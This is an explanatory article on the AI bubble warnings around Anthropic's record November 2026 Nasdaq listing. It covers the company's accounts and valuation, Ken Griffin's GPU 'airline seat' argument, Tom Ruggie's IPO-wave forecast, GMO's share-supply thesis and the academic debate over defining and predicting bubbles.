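# AI bubble warnings around Anthropic's stock market listing in autumn 2026

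## What was Anthropic selling, and what does it mean to call a market a bubble?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude family of AI models. On 19 November 2026 its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange after the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the weeks before the sale, several prominent investors and commentators warned that AI shares were in a bubble or soon would be, while the valuation under discussion for Anthropic fell from $2 trillion toward $1.5 trillion. Judging those warnings requires some knowledge of the company's accounts and a definition of "bubble", a word economists have argued over for decades.

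### The company and its need for capital

Seven cofounders started Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. According to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), it had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026. Its customers are mostly businesses, and most of them pay by use. Anthropic charges for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September.

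Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts it at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Few companies have grown this fast, but the income is less secure than subscription income because customers who pay per token can use fewer tokens the next month. It is also concentrated, with five customers supplying about a quarter of revenue in those nine months. Nearly half of all revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for the same users.

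Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense. The company needs it to train each new model and to run its models for customers every day. To secure enough of it, Anthropic has signed compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing power in future years, many of which it cannot cancel. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* put the total at about $900.9 billion on 10 November. Anthropic had ample cash when it went to the market. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), put its reserves at $131 billion in late October. But the commitments were nearly seven times as large as the reserves, and the company has to meet them from future revenue, borrowing or selling shares.

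### What a buyer got

A company that wants to list in the United States must file a prospectus, called an S-1 after its form number, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose its finances and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers Class A shares to the public, with one vote per share. The founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Buyers of Class A shares therefore acquired a claim on future profits but very little say in how the company pursues them.

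Anthropic (2026) announced the final terms on 18 November: 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports the total as a record $81.3 billion. Other reports give $79.4 billion, which excludes some 24 million shares sold by existing shareholders, who kept the money. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, and seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. Oreskovic estimated that Anthropic could raise $118 billion in total.

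A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. After the offering, Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares, which at $83 each gives a valuation of $1.11 trillion. Investors may also count shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as stock promised to employees, which gives a fully diluted valuation. The $1.5 trillion in most headlines is the fully diluted figure, and it implies roughly 18 billion shares.

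The $1.5 trillion valuation applies the $83 investors paid per share to the whole company, though they bought only a small part of it. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the shares on sale, including the banks' extra ones, at only about 8.4% of those outstanding. Most of the others were under a lock-up, a period after an IPO in which existing shareholders may not sell. During a lock-up, the price reflects what buyers will pay for a limited supply, and it may change when more holders are free to sell.

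To decide whether a valuation is high, investors usually compare it with a year of revenue or profit. Anthropic has grown too fast for any past year to be a useful comparison. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is about 327 times its 2025 revenue. Analysts therefore use run-rate revenue, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, and $1.5 trillion is about 22 times that. Run-rate revenue is a reasonable measure for a growing company, but it assumes that revenue will stay at the latest quarter's level.

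Anthropic reports an adjusted operating profit, which is profit from running the business, not counting certain items chosen by the company, mainly pay in shares and non-cash donations. But it also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that loss came from convertible notes, which Anthropic issued to raise money and which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares gain value, so do the notes, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss.

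### From private round to first trade

In May 2026 private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026) and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC, which lets the regulator begin its review before the public sees the accounts. The draft leaked in late September, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reviewed its figures on 29 September. Anthropic met investors on 14 October and filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed that day. It set the share price on 18 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

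Anyone who warned about Anthropic's price before 26 October was therefore working from leaks and private briefings. The price range came even later. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The next day, the company sold more shares than proposed, at a higher price.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops AI models, went public before Anthropic. It began trading on 12 June after raising $75 billion, then the largest IPO on record (Cohen, 2026, *AI IPO wave will inflate a bubble, warns advisor*). It sold 555.56 million shares at $135 each. Anthropic raised more money, but SpaceX had the higher valuation at its offering price, $1.77 trillion. In July the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion, which puts it third in the ranking in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled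 off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is Anthropic's closest rival, told *Fortune* on 11 September that OpenAI would not list in 2026.

OpenAI's decision left Anthropic as the first listed company whose main business is building frontier AI models. Until then, limited groups of investors had set the prices of such companies every few months in private funding rounds. Will Rhind, head of the fund company GraniteShares, told Almazora that every private AI company would now be measured against Anthropic's daily public price. A fall in that price would therefore affect many more people than Anthropic's shareholders.

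### What makes a rise in prices a bubble

A bubble is a period in which prices rise well above what future profits can justify and later fall sharply. This definition is hard to apply at the time because nobody can observe future profits and the fall has not happened yet.

A standard formula shows how much room for disagreement this leaves. Suppose a share will pay its owner an amount *D* next year, the payment will grow at a rate *g* for ever, and investors want a return of *r* a year. The share is then worth

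*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

With a payment of $1, a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, the share is worth $25. If growth is 6% instead, it is worth $50. Two investors can therefore agree on everything about a company today but differ by two percentage points on its long-term growth, and one will call a price a bubble while the other considers it fair. Reasonable forecasts differ by much more than that for a company whose revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025.

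A later crash does not settle whether a price was a bubble either. Suppose a company has even odds of being worth $2.5 trillion if its technology succeeds and $0.5 trillion if it fails. A fair price today is $1.5 trillion. If the technology fails, the price will fall by two thirds and people will say that it was a bubble all along, although the buyers made no mistake. A sound business can also be overpriced. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the internet boom of the late 1990s. The company went on to become one of the most valuable in the world, but those who bought at the top waited about a decade to get their money back.

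Eugene Fama, the University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, goes further and doubts that the word is useful. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable steep fall, and he found no reliable evidence that anyone can predict such falls. On his view, the idea helps only if it tells investors when to sell. Otherwise, "bubble" is just a name people give to a rise after prices have crashed. Fama also pointed to a bias in how the public remembers forecasts. Somebody is always saying that prices are too high, and only those who turn out to be right become famous.

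The internet boom lends this objection considerable support. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in a speech in December 1996. The Nasdaq Composite index nearly quadrupled from then until its peak in March 2000, before losing more than three quarters of its value. An investor who sold after Greenspan's speech missed three years of large gains. But at its low in 2002 the index was below its level on the day of the speech, so his worry seems to have had some basis. Fama's critics add that a person can know a price is too high without being able to profit from it, since betting against a rising share is expensive and the price may keep rising until the investor runs out of money.

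Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You answered Fama in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019) with a working definition of a bubble that avoids the question of fair value. They studied American industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years and had beaten the wider market by a similar margin, and they counted a crash if prices then fell by 40% or more within the next two years. As Fama would expect, average returns after these booms were not unusually poor. But larger booms were more likely to be followed by a crash, and certain features, including the issue of new shares, helped distinguish the booms that crashed from those that did not.

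This definition is useful because it allows a warning to be proved wrong. It fits the warnings of autumn 2026 imperfectly, since Greenwood and his coauthors studied whole industries with long price records, and Anthropic was a single company with no price record. For a share sold at $83, a 40% fall would mean a price below about $50, and the two-year window for such a fall runs until November 2028.

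## What did Ken Griffin say about an AI bubble?

Ken Griffin, the founder of Citadel, one of the world's largest hedge funds, told Bloomberg on 20 October 2026 that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. Outlets in America, Britain and China used those two words in headlines the next day. The rest of the interview, in which Griffin explained how an AI bust might begin and why he still expected great companies to come out of it, got much less attention.

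### Griffin's audience and interests

TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026) places the interview at the Future of Global Markets Conference in New York but doesn't name the host. 赵, in *“对冲基金界乔丹”：AI“几乎肯定”目前处于泡沫之中*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, calls the event Citadel's own annual conference. The host seems to be Citadel Securities, a separate trading firm that Griffin also founded. According to Citadel Securities' *Future of Global Markets 2025 Conference*, the firm ran the previous year's edition for more than 300 senior people from asset managers, hedge funds, central banks and sovereign wealth funds. A Bloomberg journalist interviewed Griffin that year too. So an outside journalist asked the questions, but Griffin was speaking at his own firm's event to the kind of institutions that trade with it.

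Both of Griffin's businesses have a stake in how markets move. Citadel manages $77 billion and, like other hedge funds, can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. Citadel Securities is a market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell shares and other assets and earns the small gap between the two prices. It does well when people trade a lot, as nervous investors do. This is no reason to think Griffin insincere. But he did not say in the reported remarks whether Citadel owned AI shares or had bet against them, so outsiders could not tell whether it would gain or lose if those shares fell. Citadel is also a customer of the AI industry. 赵 reports that it gave all its equity researchers an AI assistant in late 2025.

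### The remarks in order

*Ken Griffin详解“AI大跌”*, by 龙, also for Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the interview. Chip shares had just gone through their longest run of losses since the financial crisis, and Dani Burger of Bloomberg asked Griffin what was happening. He answered that people had started to do their homework. For two years, he said, investors had made money by buying almost anything that goes into a data center, from Nvidia's processors to memory chips and capacitors, but now they were asking what each company would earn.

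Griffin then described three problems they might find. Rents for AI chips could collapse if supply overtook demand. Investors had assumed that chips would earn money for too many years. And corporate customers were scrutinizing their AI bills, because American companies had been "very uneven" in getting value from the models. The shrewdest customers, he said, were working out which tasks justified the high prices of OpenAI and Anthropic and which could run cheaply on open models, which anyone can download. He gave no figures for these claims in the reported remarks.

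Burger cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic could spend $750 billion on additional computing power, and asked whether such plans conflicted with customers' efforts to limit their spending. Griffin agreed that they did. He said Anthropic's success would depend on making its models essential in every industry. For example, if a model helped cure cancer, every pharmaceutical company would pay whatever it cost. He added that nobody yet knew whether that would happen.

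This was the only part of the reported interview about Anthropic itself. Griffin set the company a test but did not predict whether it would pass, and he did not call it overvalued. Its final accounts were not yet public when he spoke, because the prospectus came out six days later.

In 龙's account, the conversation turned to bubbles only after this. English-language reports quote the words "almost certainly" and paraphrase the rest of the sentence. In 龙's Chinese translation, Griffin says that there is almost certainly a *partial* bubble at this moment, which is a weaker claim than the headlines make. The qualifier may be the translator's, but it matters because a partial bubble could leave many AI companies fairly priced. Others had already distinguished overpriced companies from fairly priced ones, though not always in the same way. At a panel on financial manias hosted by the Milken Institute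 (2026) in May, one speaker thought that chip companies deserved their high prices but worried about firms that needed hundreds of billions of dollars to survive until their business model improved. Griffin's first two problems affect the owners of chips, whose spending is the chip makers' revenue.

He was also relaxed about the prospect. "Any radical transformation of our economy is generally intertwined with a bubble," he told Burger, and the companies that come through it lead their markets for decades. He said he wished he had kept his Amazon shares. The Chinese portal 东方财富网 noted in *对冲基金一哥：AI"几乎肯定"处于泡沫中* (2026) that Griffin was not urging anyone to get out of AI investments. He named no date, no share and no price at which he would buy or sell, which makes his warning very hard to prove wrong. A crash in either 2027 or 2031 would fit it, whereas the definition by Greenwood and his coauthors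 requires a fall of 40% within two years.

### Why AI chips might be priced like airline seats

In the interview, Griffin compared graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI models, to aircraft. An aircraft is expensive to buy, but one more passenger on a scheduled flight costs the airline almost nothing, so it makes money by selling an otherwise empty seat for $20. Because every airline with empty seats reasons the same way, too many seats on a route can send fares into what Griffin called free fall. He argued that GPUs are also expensive to buy and cheap to run, and that nobody can store an unused hour of computing and sell it later.

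Suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $52,560, or $1 for every hour of a six-year life, ignoring interest. Electricity and other running costs add $0.30 an hour. The owner's position at different rents is then as follows.

| Rent per hour | Left after running costs | Left after the cost of the chip as well |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.70 | $0.70 profit |
| $1.30 | $1.00 | $0 |
| $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.80 loss |
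| Chip stands idle | $0 | $1.00 loss |

The owner needs $1.30 an hour to justify buying the chip, but after buying it, any rent above $0.30 is better than none. If there are 100 such chips and customers want only 80, the owners of the other 20 will undercut the rest, who must then lower their own rents or lose customers. Rent could fall from $2.00 to just above $0.30, a drop of up to 85%, before any owner has a reason to switch a chip off.

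Griffin worried about how long a chip would keep earning money. On the same figures, if it earns money for only three years, its cost doubles to $2 an hour, and a rent of $2.00 that looked profitable becomes a loss of $0.30. He said owners were still charging very high rents for chips five or six years old, but he doubted that this would last another five or six years. He said investors could no longer value a chip's seventh, eighth or ninth year as generously as they had twelve months earlier.

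The airline comparison was at least two years old. The programmer Willison (2024) quoted a passage in which the investor David Cahn made it, and Cahn added that prices fall to running costs only where rivals sell much the same thing. The owner of the only railway between two cities can keep fares high however cheap the trains are to run, but Cahn pointed out that new companies kept entering the business of renting out GPUs.

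Griffin himself cited the telecoms crash as a precedent. In the late 1990s, companies laid far more optical fiber than anyone needed, and much of it stayed "dark", meaning it never carried a signal. By 2001, according to divergentcompute's *Dark Fiber, Again*, carriers were renting capacity to one another at any price and then going bankrupt. Telecom shares worldwide lost more than $2 trillion.

In October 2026 there was no such glut. In *马斯克、皮查伊与格里芬的AI算力分歧*, 张 contrasted Griffin's argument with statements by two executives whose companies sell computing power. SpaceX reported its results on the day of the interview, and its finance chief said new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year. Elon Musk thought the period might shrink to six months in 2027, and said the shortage had pushed rents for some older Nvidia chips above those for newer ones. Sundar Pichai, Google's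 chief executive, said customers were finding it extremely hard to reserve capacity for 2027. He rejected the fiber comparison outright, because Google was using all its computing capacity and running short every day.

Both men had an interest in saying so, but rental prices supported their claim. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that by spring 2026 the rent for Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract had risen 40% from its October 2025 low. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, endorsed Griffin's warning on 26 October. But IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* (2026) acknowledged that rents did not yet indicate an oversupply. Burry had also accused big technology companies of hiding $176 billion of costs by overstating how long their servers would last. Duprey (2026), in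 *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, answered that customers were still paying well for old chips.

These figures are good evidence against a glut in 2026 but weak evidence about 2028. Griffin had already granted that old chips were earning high rents. His claim was about what happens once supply catches up, and shortages lead companies to build more. Pichai said that a data center takes two to three years to go from decision to operation, so capacity that companies order at the high prices of 2026 will arrive in 2028 or 2029, whatever demand is by then. SpaceX alone planned to add 10 gigawatts of computing in 2027, which would more than quadruple what it expected to have at the end of 2026.

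A short payback period is a better answer to Griffin. In the example above, an owner charging $2.00 an hour needs about three and a half years to recover the price of the chip, so a glut in the second year would be ruinous. An owner who recovers it in one year, as SpaceX said it could, will have made a profit before any glut arrives. Cheaper computing would also attract new customers, since some tasks are worth running at $1.00 an hour but not at $2.00. That would slow the fall in rents, though it might not stop it.

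A glut of computing power could help or hurt Anthropic. The company rents most of the computing power it uses, so it would normally gain if rents fell. But it has also signed contracts it cannot cancel, and might have to keep paying 2026 prices while a competitor rented the same chips for much less and undercut it.

### Amazon, and the companies that were not Amazon

Griffin offered the consolation that companies that survive a bubble lead their markets for decades. Amazon is the strongest example, but its shares fell 94%, from $106.69 in December 1999 to $5.97 in September 2001 (not adjusted for a later share split), and did not regain their peak until October 2009. A 94% fall would take an Anthropic share bought at $83 to less than $5.

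Amazon's revenue rose from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $3.1 billion in 2001, but the price investors would pay for each dollar of that revenue collapsed. Amazon was also lucky to raise about $670 million from convertible bonds in February 2000, just before the market turned. A company that raises a lot of money near the top of a boom is more likely to survive when the boom ends. That is an argument for Anthropic's enormous share sale from the company's point of view, but it doesn't apply to the investors who supply the money.

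Many of Amazon's contemporaries failed. Pets.com, which sold pet food online, went public in February 2000 and announced in November that it was closing. Webvan, an online grocer worth about $8 billion after its first day of trading in 1999, went bankrupt in July 2001, a few months after the toy seller eToys. Their ideas were reasonable, and people now buy pet food, groceries and toys online, often from Amazon.

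Suppose an investor had put equal sums into Amazon, Webvan and eToys at Amazon's peak in December 1999. Ten years later, about 42% of the money was left. But by the end of 2025, Amazon was worth more than forty times its 1999 peak, and the three holdings together had grown about fourteenfold, or more than 10% a year. This supports Griffin, provided that the investor picked Amazon and held it through a 94% loss, but Griffin himself picked Amazon and then sold it.

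Shareholders can do badly even if the company survives. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was among the most valuable companies in the world in March 2000 and has led its market ever since. But its shares were so expensive in 2000 that they did not close above that year's peak until December 2025.

The first public buyers of Amazon got a much better deal, because the company's 1997 IPO valued it at only $438 million. At the bottom of the dot-com crash, they still had about four times their money. Anthropic's IPO valued it at about 2,500 times Amazon's IPO valuation. Anthropic may become as important as Amazon, but far more of its growth was already in the price when its public shareholders bought in.

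### What a bubble leaves behind

The economist Carlota Perez offers a theory that supports Griffin's remark that radical change usually comes with a bubble. Her *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) studies five great waves of technology, from the first factories of the 1770s to the computer. She argues that each wave begins with an installation period, in which financiers invest heavily in the new technology, share prices rise beyond what profits justify, and a crash follows. The money still pays for railways, power grids or cables that cautious investors would not have funded. In the later deployment period, the rest of the economy uses this infrastructure and the gains spread widely. Perez thinks this outcome depends on governments reforming finance and other institutions after the crash, a step missing from Griffin's version.

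Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, made a similar case in October 2025, when he called the AI boom an "industrial bubble", as The Daily Upside's *Bubble Fears Surface as Bull Market Turns Three* reported. He meant a bubble whose inventions society keeps after investors lose their money.

AI fits the pattern less neatly than railways do. Victorian shareholders lost fortunes in the railway mania of the 1840s, but trains ran on the track for generations. Dark fiber could also sit unused for years and still be useful when customers came, but AI chips lose their value too quickly for that. If Griffin is right that investors overestimate how long the chips will earn money, those left idle in a glut will be close to worthless by the time demand recovers. The buildings, power connections and knowledge of how to build good models would last longer. But a large part of the spending goes on short-lived equipment,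 so an AI bust would probably leave less behind, for each dollar lost, than the telecoms bust did.

The theory is also a poor guide to timing. Perez dates the start of the computer revolution to 1971 and its great bubble to the late 1990s. In a 2024 essay she treated AI as a later stage of that revolution, not a new one, so her theory does not clearly predict a bubble in 2026. Some bubbles also come without a transformation. Shares in 3D-printing companies soared in 2013 and collapsed over the next two years, and the companies that survived stayed small. History gives good reason to expect a bubble in AI shares at some stage, but not to conclude that October 2026 was near the top.

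### From "garbage" to a "golden era"

Griffin's opinion of AI had changed a lot in the year before the interview. At the 2025 conference, he said the technology might take 20 or 30 years to fulfill its promise and predicted that winners and losers would separate as they did after the dot-com crash, according to Webull's *Ken Griffin Warns AI Boom Could Take Decades, Not Years*. He was harsher in Davos in January 2026. 1001rss' *Citadel's CEO on the AI boom* reports that he answered "Of course" when asked about hype and said the tools failed when people tested them in depth. He also called their output "garbage".

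By May he had changed his mind. According to Hedgeweek, he told an audience at Stanford's business school that AI had quickly become "profoundly more powerful" and that he had gone home "fairly depressed" about how this would affect society. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as ‘garbage.’*, wrote that the reversal took a few months.

In October Griffin still expected AI to eliminate some well-paid office jobs, such as translation, but also foresaw a "golden era for entrepreneurs". He had already spoken of a "golden age" of entrepreneurship, and of AI destroying the advantages that protect established companies, in an interview that Goldman Sachs (2026) published on 9 July. TechSpot and 赵 both wrongly present his October optimism as new.

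In January Griffin doubted that AI worked well, but by October he thought it worked very well and doubted that investors would earn what they expected from it. Both of his October views can be true, because a technology that makes it easier to start a company and challenge an incumbent can also make it easier to challenge the companies that sell it. Griffin's customers comparing Anthropic's prices with those of open models were an early example.

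## Would a wave of AI listings create a bubble, as Tom Ruggie warned?

Tom Ruggie, a Florida wealth manager, expected the stock market debuts of the largest private AI companies, including Anthropic, to create an AI bubble soon. He said that investors were not in one yet, nearly two weeks before Griffin said that they were almost certainly in a bubble.

### A boom first, then a bubble

Ruggie founded and runs Destiny Family Office, which manages money for wealthy clients. In an interview published on 7 October 2026, he told Cohen that the listings would set off a "feeding frenzy" among people afraid of missing out. He was thinking of the internet boom, when nearly everything rose until the market turned. Current prices did not worry him, and he said Nvidia's valuation was "not out of whack at all" for a company growing so fast. He thought the next 12 to 18 months would be among the strongest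 investors had seen, with some setbacks, and that Anthropic would be "the most successful public company perhaps ever".

Anthropic's shares could be in a bubble even if the company became a great success, as Amazon's were in 1999, but Ruggie did not say what price would be too high. Unlike Griffin, he did give a timetable. Counting from October 2026, the strong period he predicted ends between October 2027 and April 2028. If AI shares crashed before then, his forecast would have been wrong, even though people might remember him as one of those who saw the crash coming.

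As his clients' private holdings went public, Ruggie planned to advise them to take out at least the money they had originally put in, which might be only 5% or 10% of what the holding was now worth. In the portfolios his firm manages, he intended to sell 20%, 30% or perhaps 40%, including some of the firm's large holdings in the Magnificent Seven, the big American technology companies that include Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

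Ruggie expected to sell too early, and selling early is expensive. If a $100 portfolio doubles and then falls by 60%, an investor who does nothing ends up with $80. One who sells 30% at the start and keeps the cash ends up with $86, and one who sells 30% at the peak ends up with $116. Most of the benefit of selling early would therefore have to come from buying back cheaply after the crash. Ruggie wanted cash on hand for that, though he admitted that clients are usually afraid to buy then.

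Ruggie's business gave him a reason to like the listings. Destiny offers clients direct stakes in private companies that are approaching a sale or a listing, and those stakes pay off best when the public is eager to buy. He told Cohen that he was holding back on any new deal unless the company could realistically list or find a buyer within 12 to 18 months, which is how long he expected the boom to last. But he also said that the best time to buy such stakes had passed and that his firm had fewer of them to offer, which suggests he wasn't only trying to sell them.

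### How scarce shares could inflate prices

Ruggie described the mood he expected but didn't explain how it would turn into a bubble. Economists have a fairly simple explanation of how it could.

When few shares are available, the price reflects the views of the most optimistic investors, as Edward Miller argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977). Suppose 1,000 investors will each buy at most one share, and their estimates of its worth are spread evenly from $0 to $100. If the company offers only 100 shares, the price will be about $90, because 100 investors think a share is worth at least that much. The other 900 think $90 is too high, but their opinion has no effect on the price unless they can bet against the share. To do that, they must borrow a share, sell it and hope to buy it back for less, and shares are hard to borrow when few are in circulation.

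Fear of missing out then raises investors' estimates of what the share is worth. If early buyers make money and everyone else responds by raising their estimate by $20, the price rises to $110, though nobody has learned anything about the company's profits. Owners of similar private companies see what the public is paying and rush to list. Their early investors, now richer on paper, have more to put into the next round of start-ups. The cycle can continue as long as enthusiasm grows faster than the supply of shares.

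SpaceX, for example, sold its shares at $135 in June, and five days after the debut they were trading near $195. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, argued that the company had engineered the jump. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Prediction* (2026), he pointed out that SpaceX had issued about 5% of its shares when 10% was customary, and compared this to Hermès creating lines outside its shops. He also said that Nasdaq had waived its usual 12-month wait before adding a new company to its indexes. Funds that copy an index have to buy whatever enters it, at any price, so an early entry adds buyers while shares are still scarce.

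A 44% rise in five days is large, but it does not prove that scarcity was responsible. Banks tend to set IPO prices low to be sure of selling all the shares, and American IPOs since 1980 have on average gained nearly a fifth on their first day.

There was less evidence of the later stages of the cycle in October. Within days of Ruggie's interview, investors rejected Firmus, an Australian company that rents out AI chips and wanted a $30 billion valuation on yearly revenue of $51 million, and its IPO collapsed. Elice, a South Korean data center company, did list, but its shares fell by about a third on the first day. McIntyre (2026), in *Anthropic Will Be The Last AI IPO Of 2026, As Industry Collapses*, took this as a sign that the money was running out and predicted that no other AI company would manage to list that year. OpenAI had already ruled out listing in 2026. Ruggie's timetable still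 allows for a frenzy in 2027.

### How new shares could end a boom

The same imaginary market shows how a wave of listings could bring prices down. If the company's early owners put another 400 shares up for sale, the buyers must include people who value the share at only $50, and the price falls to that level even though nobody has changed their mind about the company. Harrison Hong, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong modeled this formally in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (2006), in which a bubble shrinks as more shares become available to trade.

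The market-wide worry is that investors have limited money for shares and must sell some of what they own to buy into a giant new listing. The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026), a column of 10 October, described Anthropic's plan to raise up to $100 billion as part of a trend that could bring too much stock to market.

The fullest version of this warning came from Ben Inker, who helps run asset allocation at GMO, a Boston investment firm with more than $80 billion under management. In *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, Inker and Pease (2026) suggested that a rising supply of shares could break the bubble even without demand for AI weakening. Companies had been shrinking the American stock market by about 1% a year by buying back more of their own shares than they sold. Inker and Pease expected supply to grow by about 5%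 a year instead, according to 方 (2026), in *GMO 警告：巨量新股供應恐壓抑市場報酬逾兩成*. They doubted there were enough buyers, because so much money is now in funds that copy an index or stay close to one.

In a podcast interview, which 龙 summarized in mid-October in *GMO高管：股票超供和AI基建放缓，將共同引爆这轮AI泡沫*, Inker said that in past years each extra 1% of market value arriving through IPOs went with a return about 4 percentage points below normal. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI could add 6% to 7.5% in about twelve months, more than in any year on record. At that rate, adding 6% would mean a return 24 points below normal. He thought share prices could fall by 35% to 50% if a glut of computing power arrived at the same time.

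There is some reason to doubt the rule of thumb here. By Inker's own account, new supply in 1999 and 2000 was a record 2.5% to 4% of the market, so he was extending the pattern well beyond the data behind it. His total also depends on OpenAI listing. Lichtenberg (2026), *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, gives figures from the fund manager Owen Lamont which imply that the American market was worth about $77 trillion in November. Inker estimated that the SpaceX shares due to become sellable within a year were worth about $2 trillion, and all of Anthropic's existing shares were worth $1.1 trillion at the IPO price. Together these come to about 4% of the market, which would match the dot-com peak and, by Inker's rule, give a shortfall of 16 points.

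Even 4% would require every shareholder who can sell to do so. Anthropic itself could raise up to $118 billion, or only about 0.15% of the market, from investors, including the private sale to its business partners.

The money paid for shares goes to the sellers, who can reinvest it. An employee who sells $1 million of Anthropic shares may well put most of the money into an index fund. Anthropic already had owners before it listed, so the listing moves a large asset from private portfolios into public ones without creating a new one of that size. The argument that listings drain money from the rest of the market is strongest when the seller spends the money, as Anthropic will on computing power, or when the buyers are funds that must sell a little of everything else to make room.

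When new listings push prices down, the drop also discourages further listings, because companies prefer not to list in a falling market, as Firmus discovered. But it does less to limit the supply of shares from companies that have already listed, because their early shareholders become free to sell on fixed dates whatever the market is doing.

### What earlier waves of new shares predict

New shares may also matter as a signal. Executives know their companies better than outsiders do and have good reason to sell stock when it is overpriced. If many of them sell at once, prices are probably high, whether or not the selling itself does any harm. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (21 November 2026) treated the surge in new shares as a possible sign that markets were overpriced.

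The Irish Times' *A $350bn Anthropic IPO doesn’t make this a bubble* (2025) had taken a calmer view, drawing on Lamont, a former University of Chicago finance professor who now works at Acadian Asset Management. He observed in December 2025 that only one of the five largest American companies was issuing shares. The others were buying theirs back, which executives don't do when they think their stock is overpriced.

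By 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic began trading, Lamont had changed his mind. He told Lichtenberg there was a 70% chance that American shares were already in an AI bubble. Companies had bought back a net $69 billion of stock in the year to November 2025. In the following year they issued a net $2.4 trillion, or 3.1% of the market's value. That was still below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021.

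Nearly all of this reversal came from SpaceX. Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value, so SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion, although it raised only $75 billion. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion. The Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion, so the rest of the American market was still buying back more stock than it sold. Lamont called the SpaceX question "tough" and said that one company did not make a wave. He also could not tell whether the technology giants were selling shares because the shares were expensive or because they needed money for data centers. Meta, for example, planned to raise nearly $98 billion in equity to pay for its AI spending. A company that needs money that badly might sell shares even if it thought the price was too low.

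Federal Reserve data suggest a broader increase. Axios' *SpaceX's arrival heralds a wave of new stock* (2026) reports that $389 billion of new stock reached the market in the first quarter of 2026, before SpaceX listed. In records going back to 1996, only early 2021 had a higher total, and the next highest was in the first quarter of 2000. But the market in 2000 was about a fifth of its present size, so the same dollar amount was far larger relative to the market.

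Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler tested how well new shares predict returns in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns* (2000). For each year from 1928 to 1997, they calculated

*S* = *e* / (*e* + *d*)

where *e* is the value of new shares that American companies issued and *d* is the value of new debt. They then looked at the stock market in the following year. After the quarter of years with the highest *S*, the market lost about 6% on average, roughly 15 percentage points worse than its usual return. Baker and Wurgler concluded that companies as a group sell shares when the whole market is too expensive.

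Alexander Butler, Gustavo Grullon and James Weston disputed this in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* (2005). They argued that if companies issue more shares whenever prices have risen, issuance will be highest near the peak, just before prices fall, and will look well timed in hindsight even if companies can't predict the market. Baker and Wurgler, with Ryan Taliaferro, answered in 2006 with simulations in which this bias was much too small to explain their result. The signal is probably real, but the evidence for it comes from one country's history and a small number of severe downturns. It is also unclear what *S* would be for 2026, because AI companies were borrowing enormous sums as well as selling shares, and debt lowers *S*.

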